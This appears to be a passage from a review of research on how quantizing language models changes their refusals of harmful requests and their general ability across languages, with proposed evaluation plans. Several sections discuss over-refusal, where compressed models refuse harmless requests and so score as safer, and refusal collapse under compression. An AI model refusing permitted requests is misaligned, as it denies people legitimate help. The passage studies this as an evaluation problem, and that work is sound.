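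where β sets how strongly to penalize weights that also matter for general ability. They calculate a fairness score in a similar way and add the two. In the main experiment β is 1, the 60% of weights with the highest totals stay at 16 bits, and AWQ rounds the rest to 4.

The remedy keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, an average of 11.2 bits per weight. FP8, a standard method, uses 8 bits per weight and lowered the share of safe answers by at most 2.4 points in any language. The remedy therefore saves less memory than a method that already worked fairly well.

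The table gives the percentage of safe answers:

| Model and language | Full precision | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
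| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Preserving the original weights should bring a model back towards its original behaviour, but Llama's share of safe answers in Arabic rose to 89.1%, almost three times its original level. At most 10.9% of its answers can therefore be invalid, compared with 46% for the original Llama. It is hard to see how rounding 40% of the weights and leaving the rest unchanged could make a model so much better at answering in Arabic.

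One explanation is that the altered model refuses much more readily. A short stock refusal is easy to write in any language, and the judge counts it as safe. Another is that something else differed between the two sets of runs. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but neither would show that the model's original safety behavior was preserved.

Al Hakim and colleagues don't report testing for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. They did compare the models' answers to general instructions with an older model's. Llama won 66.8% of these comparisons at full precision and 74.4% with protected weights, so it wasn't refusing everything. But general instructions include few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and the result doesn't cover Korean or Arabic.

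Over-refusal is a particular concern in those languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training in five languages, including Arabic and Korean, on harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects. The study measured how much safety training worsened the answers by counting how often a judge preferred the answer from the model without it. This happened more often in most of the non-English languages than in English.

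The experiment also needs a version that keeps a random 60% of the weights at 16 bits, to show whether the choice of weights matters. Al Hakim and colleagues ran a related check for bias only. When they instead protected the weights in Gemma that mattered most for general ability, it scored 64.9 on StereoSet, below the 66.0 it scored with plain AWQ. They also tried keeping only 20% of Llama's weights at 16 bits, averaging 6.4 bits per weight. On one set of English harmful requests, 6.7% of answers were harmful, compared with 9.7% at full precision, but SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They didn't test this 20% version in Korean or Arabic.

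### Can quality scores stand in for safety tests?

English-only studies can at least show whether compression affects refusals and ability differently. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights, including GGUF files at seven levels of precision and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ models. In nine versions, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

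| Version | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GGUF at about 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GGUF at about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

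Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions are on this list. Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure, for 36 pairs. In each pair, higher quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

This is strong evidence that a developer can't approve a quantized model on such quality scores alone, but weaker evidence that models stop refusing harmful requests before they lose ability. The quality score in the table, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. A score that rises 8 points when a model is rounded to 4 bits probably isn't a close measure of ability. The judge also had to label each answer as either a refusal or compliance, so a nonsensical answer could count as a lost refusal.

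Kadadekar looked for signs of the damage inside the models. Refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and that direction hardly changed in any quantized version, even where refusals collapsed. This resembles the finding that models can internally represent a request in a low-resource language as harmful without refusing it. But this doesn't show that compression and scarce training text break refusals in the same way.

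The wording of refusals was a better guide. In the damaged versions, refusals lost their usual opening phrases and became longer and more varied. An index based on these changes flagged all nine damaged versions and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the other 35 compressed versions as low risk. Kadadekar tuned the index on the same English results, so it would need retuning for other languages.

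Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compare ability and safety in English more closely in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*. They gave two models 1,067 difficult safety prompts and also tested them on SafetyBench. QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM are further quantization methods. The table gives each change as a percentage of the full-precision score.

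| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B, SafetyBench | Mistral-7B, safe answers | Mistral-7B, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | −3.8% | −1.9% | −2.0% | +0.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | +0.2% | +0.9% | −9.9% | −9.5% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | −9.3% | −14.3% | −6.3% | −4.1% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | −4.3% | −19.1% | −8.2% | −4.1% |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | −9.5% | −26.0% | −17.3% | −11.8% |

In Mistral, safe answers fell by a larger share than SafetyBench accuracy with every method, while in Llama, SafetyBench accuracy usually fell by the larger share. The comparison is rough because SafetyBench tests knowledge of safety rather than general ability, but it gives no reason to expect safety and ability to fail in the same order in every model.

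Kharinaev and colleagues also had five linguists rate answers from some of the Llama versions, with a separate category for broken answers (gibberish or repetition). With 2-bit QuIP#, unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5% and broken ones from 0.7% to 6.3%. About half the loss of safe answers in English therefore came from an increase in unsafe ones, unlike Llama's losses in Arabic and Korean with GPTQ.

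Quantization barely changed how often Beam, a newer model, refused harmful requests or complied with harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for harmful requests of 88.9% at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 and 88.5% at 4. Compliance rates for harmless requests were 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1%. At 4 bits, Beam also kept about 99% of its median benchmark score. The report doesn't break down the safety results by language, so a loss in a language that supplies few of the prompts could go unnoticed.

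### Is 4-bit damage more than random noise?

Any small change to a model's weights could alter some refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether quantization has more effect than random changes of the same size. The study covered three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, again in English.

Plain 4-bit rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate from 45.0% to 34.8% on 400 requests designed to get past a model's safety training. In a different stress test, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers from 18.0% to 24.2%. Based on Kaya's own labels, that increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test, and no 8-bit version changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

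To compare these effects with noise, Kaya took the rounding error for every weight and made altered copies of the two affected models:

- Three copies shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights.
- Three copies replaced the errors with random numbers, scaled to the same overall size.
- One copy reversed every error, so that a weight that rounding had raised by 0.04 went down by 0.04 instead.

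Real rounding raised harmful answers by 6.2 points in Qwen and lowered compliance by 10.3 points in Llama. The six random copies changed these measures by an average of +0.4 and −1.1 points, both indistinguishable from zero. Reversing the rounding errors gave estimates in the opposite direction, −3.0 and +3.7 points, although neither was significant alone. These results suggest that the particular pattern of the rounding errors, rather than their size, caused the shifts.

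Six random copies is a small sample, however, and some of them changed Llama's compliance a lot. The shuffled copies changed it by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, an average of almost half the real effect. A single random change to the weights can evidently shift refusals by several points.

The 4-bit version of Llama complied less often, but it was no better at recognizing harm. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of an attack, while its refusal rate for plainly worded harmless requests barely changed. Al Hakim and colleagues' remedy still needs this kind of check on harmless requests.

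Refusals can also change before standard quality measures do. When Kaya applied only half of each rounding error to Llama, Llama's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, but the model refused more, complying 5.8 points less often. Kaya didn't test it on general tasks, so other abilities may have changed too.

Quantizing the same model differently can remove the effect. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and a common 4-bit GGUF format produced neither shift. That format also changed refusals by less than 3 points in every model in Kadadekar's tests. Al Hakim and colleagues tested only one version of each model per method, so a loss in Korean or Arabic may be specific to that version rather than a general effect of 4-bit quantization.

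### Has anyone measured both in each language?

It is still unclear whether safety fails first outside English, because no completed study appears to have measured both refusals and general ability in each language before and after compression. The Qwen results are consistent with a small loss of safety in Korean and Arabic, while the larger Llama losses look mainly like lost ability.

An undergraduate researcher in Mumbai proposed the missing experiment in August 2026, in a funding request titled *quantization and the multilingual safety gap*. It would compare Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at 16 and 4 bits in ten languages. Each version would be given the harmful requests that Al Hakim and colleagues used and questions from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test. If refusals in Hindi fell much more than reading scores, a general loss of ability in Hindi would be a less likely explanation for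 the drop in refusals.

With only two levels of precision, the experiment could show whether refusals fall by a larger proportion than reading ability, but not which starts to fall first as compression increases. The proposal also doesn't mention harmless requests, so a model that simply refused more often would look safer.

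## What evaluation would reveal unequal damage?

An evaluation has to compare a compressed model with its full-precision version on the same questions, separately for each language or group, to reveal unequal damage. Many existing studies use too few questions to tell a real difference between languages from chance.

### What should developers compare?

The evaluation should compare a model's results on each question before and after compression. Published scores don't always allow this. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected question-level results from public evaluations and had to leave out some comparisons because the two versions of a model had answered different questions.

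The prompt, the software, the rule for reading off the answer and the batches (the sets of questions that a model processes together) should also stay the same. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested a common 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), on six models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8–6.4% of the 8-bit answers. Depending on the model, this was 57–119% of the number of answers changed by quantization itself. Running one question at a time avoids the problem, and NF4 is hardly affected.

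Developers should test several levels of compression, because models fail at very different levels. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) quantized the attention cache of eleven chat models without changing their weights. This cache stores numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and in long conversations it can take up most of the memory. On 520 harmful requests in English, a 4-bit cache cut Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals from 99.0% to 10.0%. Gemma-2-9B still refused 98.3% with a 3-bit cache, and its refusals collapsed only at 2 bits.

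The number of bits doesn't fully describe a format. With its cache in one 8-bit format, Qwen running in a widely used serving program complied with 30.3% of the requests it had originally refused, compared with 7.1% in another 8-bit format. A developer should therefore test the exact file and settings that users will run, along with a milder and a harsher version of the compression, which help show whether refusals or ability fall first.

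Ability tests should include written answers as well as multiple choice, since pruning lowered Qwen3-8B's Swahili accuracy far more on written answers. Soualhi's comparison of phone-sized models left out open-ended tasks, so it may have missed some of the damage.

A single compressed file may also not show how its method typically performs. Singh compressed several models to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, repeating each compression with five different random samples of the same calibration text. In five of eight combinations of model and test, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. A loss in Swahili could likewise appear in one file but not in another made with the same method.

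### Which scale should they use?

Which language appears to have lost more can depend on how the loss is measured. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, rounding Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits lowered its score on Global MMLU's four-option exam questions from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 52.1% to 30.7% in Japanese. English lost more percentage points (22.9 versus 21.4), but Japanese lost a larger share of its original score (41% versus 35%).

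| Measure of loss | English | Japanese | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 22.9 | 21.4 | English |
| Share of the original score | 35% | 41% | Japanese |
| Share of the margin above chance | 58% | 79% | Japanese |
| Increase in wrong answers | 65% | 45% | English |

The loss in percentage points measures how many more mistakes users will see. For every 100 questions, the 3-bit model gives about 23 more wrong answers in English and 21 more in Japanese. Each score has a reported standard error of 0.4 points, so the 1.5-point difference between the losses could be due to chance.

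Expressing the compressed model's score as a share of its original score works well for tests where guessing earns nothing, such as those that measure written answers or refusals. If a model wrote 60 correct answers before compression and 30 afterwards, it has lost half of them. This measure is misleading on multiple-choice tests, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses both before and after compression.

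For multiple-choice tests, the margin above chance is a better measure of how much ability remains. Guessing would score 25% here, so English kept 16.8 of its 39.7 points above chance, while Japanese kept only 5.7 of 27.1. This measure is unreliable for a language that starts close to chance. A fall from 27% to 26% would remove half the margin, but a one-point change is usually noise. The measure is also misleading when a model stops giving valid answers. In Soualhi's tests, Qwen 3.5 2B fell below chance in Russian, which works out as a loss of 118% of its margin.

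The relative increase in wrong answers is a useful measure when each mistake can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis. But it tends to make the best-served groups look worst, because their error rates start low and a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a doubling.

Even on the same scale, the language that loses more can differ between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, English fell from 55.5% to 39.9% and Japanese from 41.6% to 30.4%. English lost slightly more of its original score (28% against 27%), the reverse of the result for Qwen, though Japanese again lost more of its margin above chance (67% against 51%). Developers should choose a scale before they see the results, and publish the scores before and after compression so that others can calculate the losses on other scales.

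### What do flips add?

A change in accuracy is the difference between the number of answers that became correct and the number that became wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting both kinds of change, which it calls flips. In its tests on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, the 8-bit version of Command R+ scored 69.5%, exactly the same as the original. But 12.4% of the outcomes, or 164 problems, had changed, so 82 answers must have become wrong and 82 correct.

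This kind of cancellation is common. In the 1,707 comparisons that Singh analysed, the median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points.

A similar overall refusal rate can also hide changes in safety, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In Xu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-7B refused 166 of 320 harmful requests (51.9%) with a 16-bit cache and 159 (49.7%) with a 4-bit one. With the 4-bit cache, it complied with 22 of the requests it had previously refused (13.3%) and refused 15 it had previously complied with. Mixtral-8x7B's refusal rate on the set of 520 requests stayed at 72.7%, although 10.6% of its refusals became compliance.

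Counting changes in only one direction can exaggerate the damage. According to the paper's abstract, a 4-bit cache makes Mistral-7B lose 15.2% of its refusals. The figures imply that 50 refusals became compliant answers and 44 compliant answers became refusals, so total refusals fell only from 328 to 322. Tossing a coin 94 times would usually produce a split at least that uneven. The result shows that Mistral's refusals were unstable, but not that the model became less safe overall.

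Some answers change even without compression. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 questions, once with nothing changed and three times with different software or hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of outcomes flipped, because tiny differences in arithmetic can add up to a different answer. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work that counts only the flips above this background level.

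A high flip rate doesn't prove that accuracy fell. One 8-bit version of Llama had a flip rate of 8.7% and no loss of accuracy. Another, with an 8-bit cache, had a flip rate of 9.0% and a statistically significant loss of 0.8 points.

The most useful report on unequal damage counts, for each language, how many answers compression changes from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers in each language, 50 get worse and 45 get better in English, while 150 get worse and 145 get better in Swahili. Accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points in both languages, but about three times as many answers change in Swahili.

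### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate. If compression has no effect on average, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and Kübler and colleagues show that

variance of the measured loss = flip rate / number of questions

If compression changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of N questions, the variance of the accuracy difference between the two versions is about 0.1/N. Treating the two versions' scores as independent would give 0.5/N for a model with 50% accuracy, so the developer would seem to need five times as many questions for the same precision.

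Unequal damage requires subtracting one language's loss from another's, which doubles the variance. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists), the formula becomes

questions per language = 2 × flip rate × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference in loss)²

If 10% of answers flip and the difference to detect is 3 points, the formula gives 2 × 0.10 × 7.84 / 0.03², or about 1,750 questions per language. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,900 questions, and a 5-point difference about 630. The formula assumes that the two languages have the same flip rate and that their flips are unrelated. If translated versions of a question tend to flip together, the developer needs somewhat fewer questions.

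A flip rate of 10% is realistic for 4-bit models. Kübler and colleagues measured 10.6% in a 24-billion-weight Mistral model and 12.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rate is probably higher in languages where the model is less certain, and doubling the rate doubles the number of questions needed.

Many of the tests in compression studies are too small to reliably detect unequal damage between languages. The table shows the smallest difference in accuracy loss between two languages that each test could detect with 80% power, assuming compression flips 10% of answers between right and wrong.

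| Test | Items per language | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU exam questions | about 14,040 | 1.1 points |
| Reading questions in the Lithuanian pruning study | 900 | 4.2 points |
| Harmful requests in the Korean and Arabic study | 315 | 7.1 points |
| Maths problems in the Aya tests | 250 | 7.9 points |
| Global PIQA everyday reasoning | about 100 | 12.5 points |

The problem is worse for small demographic groups. BBQ has only 64 questions about short people, so a developer could detect an extra loss for that group only if it reached about 11 points, even if they knew the overall loss exactly.

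Bias tests also tend to put different groups into the same sentence templates, so the questions aren't fully independent. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, estimates that this raises the smallest effect that 100 pairs of questions can detect from 0.28 to 0.32 standard deviations, which is like losing almost a quarter of the pairs.

Developers can save computation by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the uncompressed Llama ten times with some randomness and identified the questions it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these questions cut one large test almost in half but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit quantization. Developers of a multilingual test would need to repeat this selection in each language, because a question that is stable in English may not be stable in Swahili. The remaining questions would also exaggerate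 the loss in points, so developers would have to convert the results back to the scale of the full test.

To show that two languages lost the same amount, a developer needs an equivalence test, which sets a margin in advance and checks that the difference lies within it in both directions. Failing to find a difference is not enough. Singh calculates that, at the median flip rate of 12%, a test with 80% power needs 1,855 questions to show that a single model's loss is within 2 points of zero.

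That number is too low. When the true loss is zero, the test can fail at either end of the margin, and Singh's formula accounts for only one. The real power is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 2,570 questions. The corrected formula gives about 1,900 questions per language, at 10% flips, to show that two languages' losses are within 3 points of each other.

### When does the scoring create the difference?

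A test can measure a loss that didn't happen if compression changes how well the scoring works. Abbas and colleagues write this as

measured change = true change + change in the measurement error

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in Swahili both before and after compression. An automatic judge recognizes 60% of those refusals before compression and 50% afterwards, because their wording has changed. The measured refusal rate falls from 48% to 40%, although the model refuses just as often.

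A judge can mislead too when its error rates are the same before and after compression. If true refusals fall by 20 points in both English and Swahili, but the judge detects 90% of refusals in English and 60% in Swahili, the measured losses will be 18 and 12 points, and Swahili will look less damaged.

Abbas and colleagues found large errors even in English. When they checked a list of 30 refusal phrases against labels from two people, the list caught only a third of the refusals in their sample. It missed some because one family of models used curly apostrophes, and others because the refusal came after a long introduction. The sample deliberately included such cases, but the list caught only 60% of the rest. A corrected version caught 80%. By the corrected list's count, 4-bit quantization lowered refusals by 4.7 points across eight models. After adjustment to match the human labels, refusals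 fell by 3.6 points and harmful answers rose by 2.6.

Better automated judges exist for English. In Xu and colleagues' study, a language model trained to detect refusals agreed with people on 94% of 200 answers, but that result doesn't show how well it would detect refusals in Yoruba.

The judge also had only two labels, refusal and compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, which suggests severely broken output. Yet the judge labelled 97% of its answers to harmless requests as refusals and 90% of its answers to harmful ones as compliance. Some of these answers may be nonsense, and a third label for broken answers would show how many. In the Arabic results for Llama-3.1-8B, broken answers made up most of the apparent loss of safety.

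Answer format is another source of error. When Singh changed the rule for extracting the final number from a model's written solutions to GSM8K, the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the solutions were the same. A compressed model that gives a correct answer in an unexpected form will be marked wrong. Developers should report accuracy and the share of answers in a valid format for each language, before and after compression.

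Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the model chooses. Abbas and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B 2,000 questions, each with a correct and a made-up answer. Four-bit quantization changed its accuracy by

- +9.8 points when they compared the average probability per token of the two answers;
- +0.8 points when they compared the total probabilities;
- −13.6 points when the model picked a letter, with the correct answer always listed first.

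On multiple-choice questions, small models often pick an answer letter by its position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. Quantization to 4 bits significantly changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option. For small models, Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing answer probabilities in more than one way. Larger models might have similar trouble with answer letters in languages they handle poorly, but the study covered only English.

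Translated tests introduce mistranslations, and Marie and Fujita point out that translated text also tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing. Their test set was translated from English, so translating it back into English may be artificially easy. That could hide some of the damage in the direction where Malayalam lost the most.

Developers who test translation should report at least two measures for each language pair. They should also report the share of outputs that are empty or in the wrong language, because COMET can miss these errors.

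### How should they handle many languages at once?

If compression harmed none of 20 languages, a developer who tests each one at the usual 5% threshold still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the results are independent. Abbas and colleagues checked 80 changes in how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 11 of them, but chance alone would produce about four.

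Holm's method keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For 20 languages, the developer sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20 and the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Qistas* applies the correction within sets of comparisons that researchers declare in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most favourable set afterwards.

Kübler and colleagues offer a second method for finding damage confined to one test among many, which would also work for languages:

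1. For each language, calculate (answers that got worse − answers that got better) / √(all flips).
2. Take the largest value.
3. Simulate the flips in every language as coin tosses, many times, and record the largest value each time.
4. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the largest value is at least as high as the real one.

Testing benchmarks separately can reveal a loss that the average hides. For an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a test on all the questions together found no significant loss (p = 0.21), but the test for the worst benchmark did (p = 0.014). The second result could be a false alarm, since this was one of many versions tested. The method also shows only that some language lost accuracy. To show that it lost more than English, the developer still has to compare the two losses.

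### Where are native speakers needed?

Developers need native speakers to check written answers and refusals in any language where nobody has compared the automatic judge's ratings with people's. Native speakers should also check machine-translated questions before the test begins. Their checks are less necessary for multiple-choice questions that other native speakers wrote.

Reviewers can focus on the requests where the judge's label changes. With 1,750 requests and a 10% flip rate, there are about 175 of these in each language. A native speaker can read both answers to each one, 350 in all, without knowing which version wrote which. The measured loss depends only on these requests, so their review corrects most of the errors that matter. Checking a random sample of the other requests would help catch changes that the judge missed.

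Abbas and colleagues also recommend labelling the answers whose outcome changes. Their sample of 51 answers from the full-precision and 4-bit models was too small to show whether the judge's errors changed with compression. They estimated the shift at anywhere from −23 to +31 points. Direct ratings of quality need large samples too, as the wide margins of error in Marchisio and colleagues' study showed.

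Even when a language has tests, none may be suitable for measuring compression damage in a particular model. Before compression, three of Soualhi's four models, including Qwen 3.5 2B, scored near or below chance on exam questions in Yoruba. On everyday questions written in Yoruba, Qwen 3.5 2B scored 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither test can measure how much Yoruba this model lost. In such cases, developers should report that the uncompressed model already fails, rather than that compression did no harm.

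Safety tests are even scarcer. No compression study appears to have measured refusals in Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no standard test of either exam knowledge or refusals.

### What do model cards report?

Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, taken from research papers, software vendors' documents and official model cards (pages that describe a model and its test results). Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was always a measured result rather than a limit set in advance. None came with results for individual test questions, and five came with too little information to check whether the test was large enough.

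The audit covered overall quality, and no one seems to have published a count of the cards that give results by language. Recent technical reports from developers suggest that the right comparison is often missing. Apple's 2026 ratings don't compare its models with uncompressed versions, and the Beam report doesn't give refusals by language.

A useful model card would have a row for each language, because a multilingual average can hide a large loss in one language. Each row would give the scores before and after compression, the number of questions, how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the share of invalid answers.

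### Two test plans

The first plan below is a minimum for a small team that wants to release or use one compressed model. The second is for a developer whose models serve many countries.

| | Small team | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Full precision and the exact compressed file | Also milder and harsher versions, with several calibration samples |
| Languages | English and the two or three that matter most to users, including the one with the least training text | All supported languages and others that many users write in |
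| Multiple choice | 1,750 questions per language | 3,900 per language, written by native speakers where possible |
| Written answers | 200 everyday requests per language | Translation, maths, long documents and everyday requests |
| Safety | 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests per language | 1,750 of each per language |
| Groups | Any group the product is meant to serve | Dialects and demographic groups, with enough questions for each |
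| Native speakers | One reads every changed refusal and a sample of the written answers | Two independently read the changed answers and a random sample of the rest |
| Published results | Scores, flips in both directions and invalid answers for each language | Also the question-level results and the margin set in advance |

Both plans should include a second run of the full-precision model to measure the background flip rate. A team that can't run the 16-bit model could rent a larger machine for a few hours. An 8-bit version is a weaker substitute because 8-bit quantization has occasionally done a lot of damage, though it usually does little.

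The small team's safety test can detect only large differences between languages, about 7 points or more when 10% of responses flip. It would detect a collapse in refusals but not a small decline. The test includes harmless requests to detect over-refusal.

The team should also decide in advance how much unequal damage it will accept. With 1,750 questions per language and 10% of answers changing between right and wrong after compression, the margin of error on the difference between two languages' accuracy losses is about 2 percentage points. If the limit is 3 points and Swahili loses 6 points more than English, the team should use more bits or another method. If Swahili loses 2 points more, the true difference could be from 0 to 4 points, so the team needs more questions before it can say that the model meets the limit.
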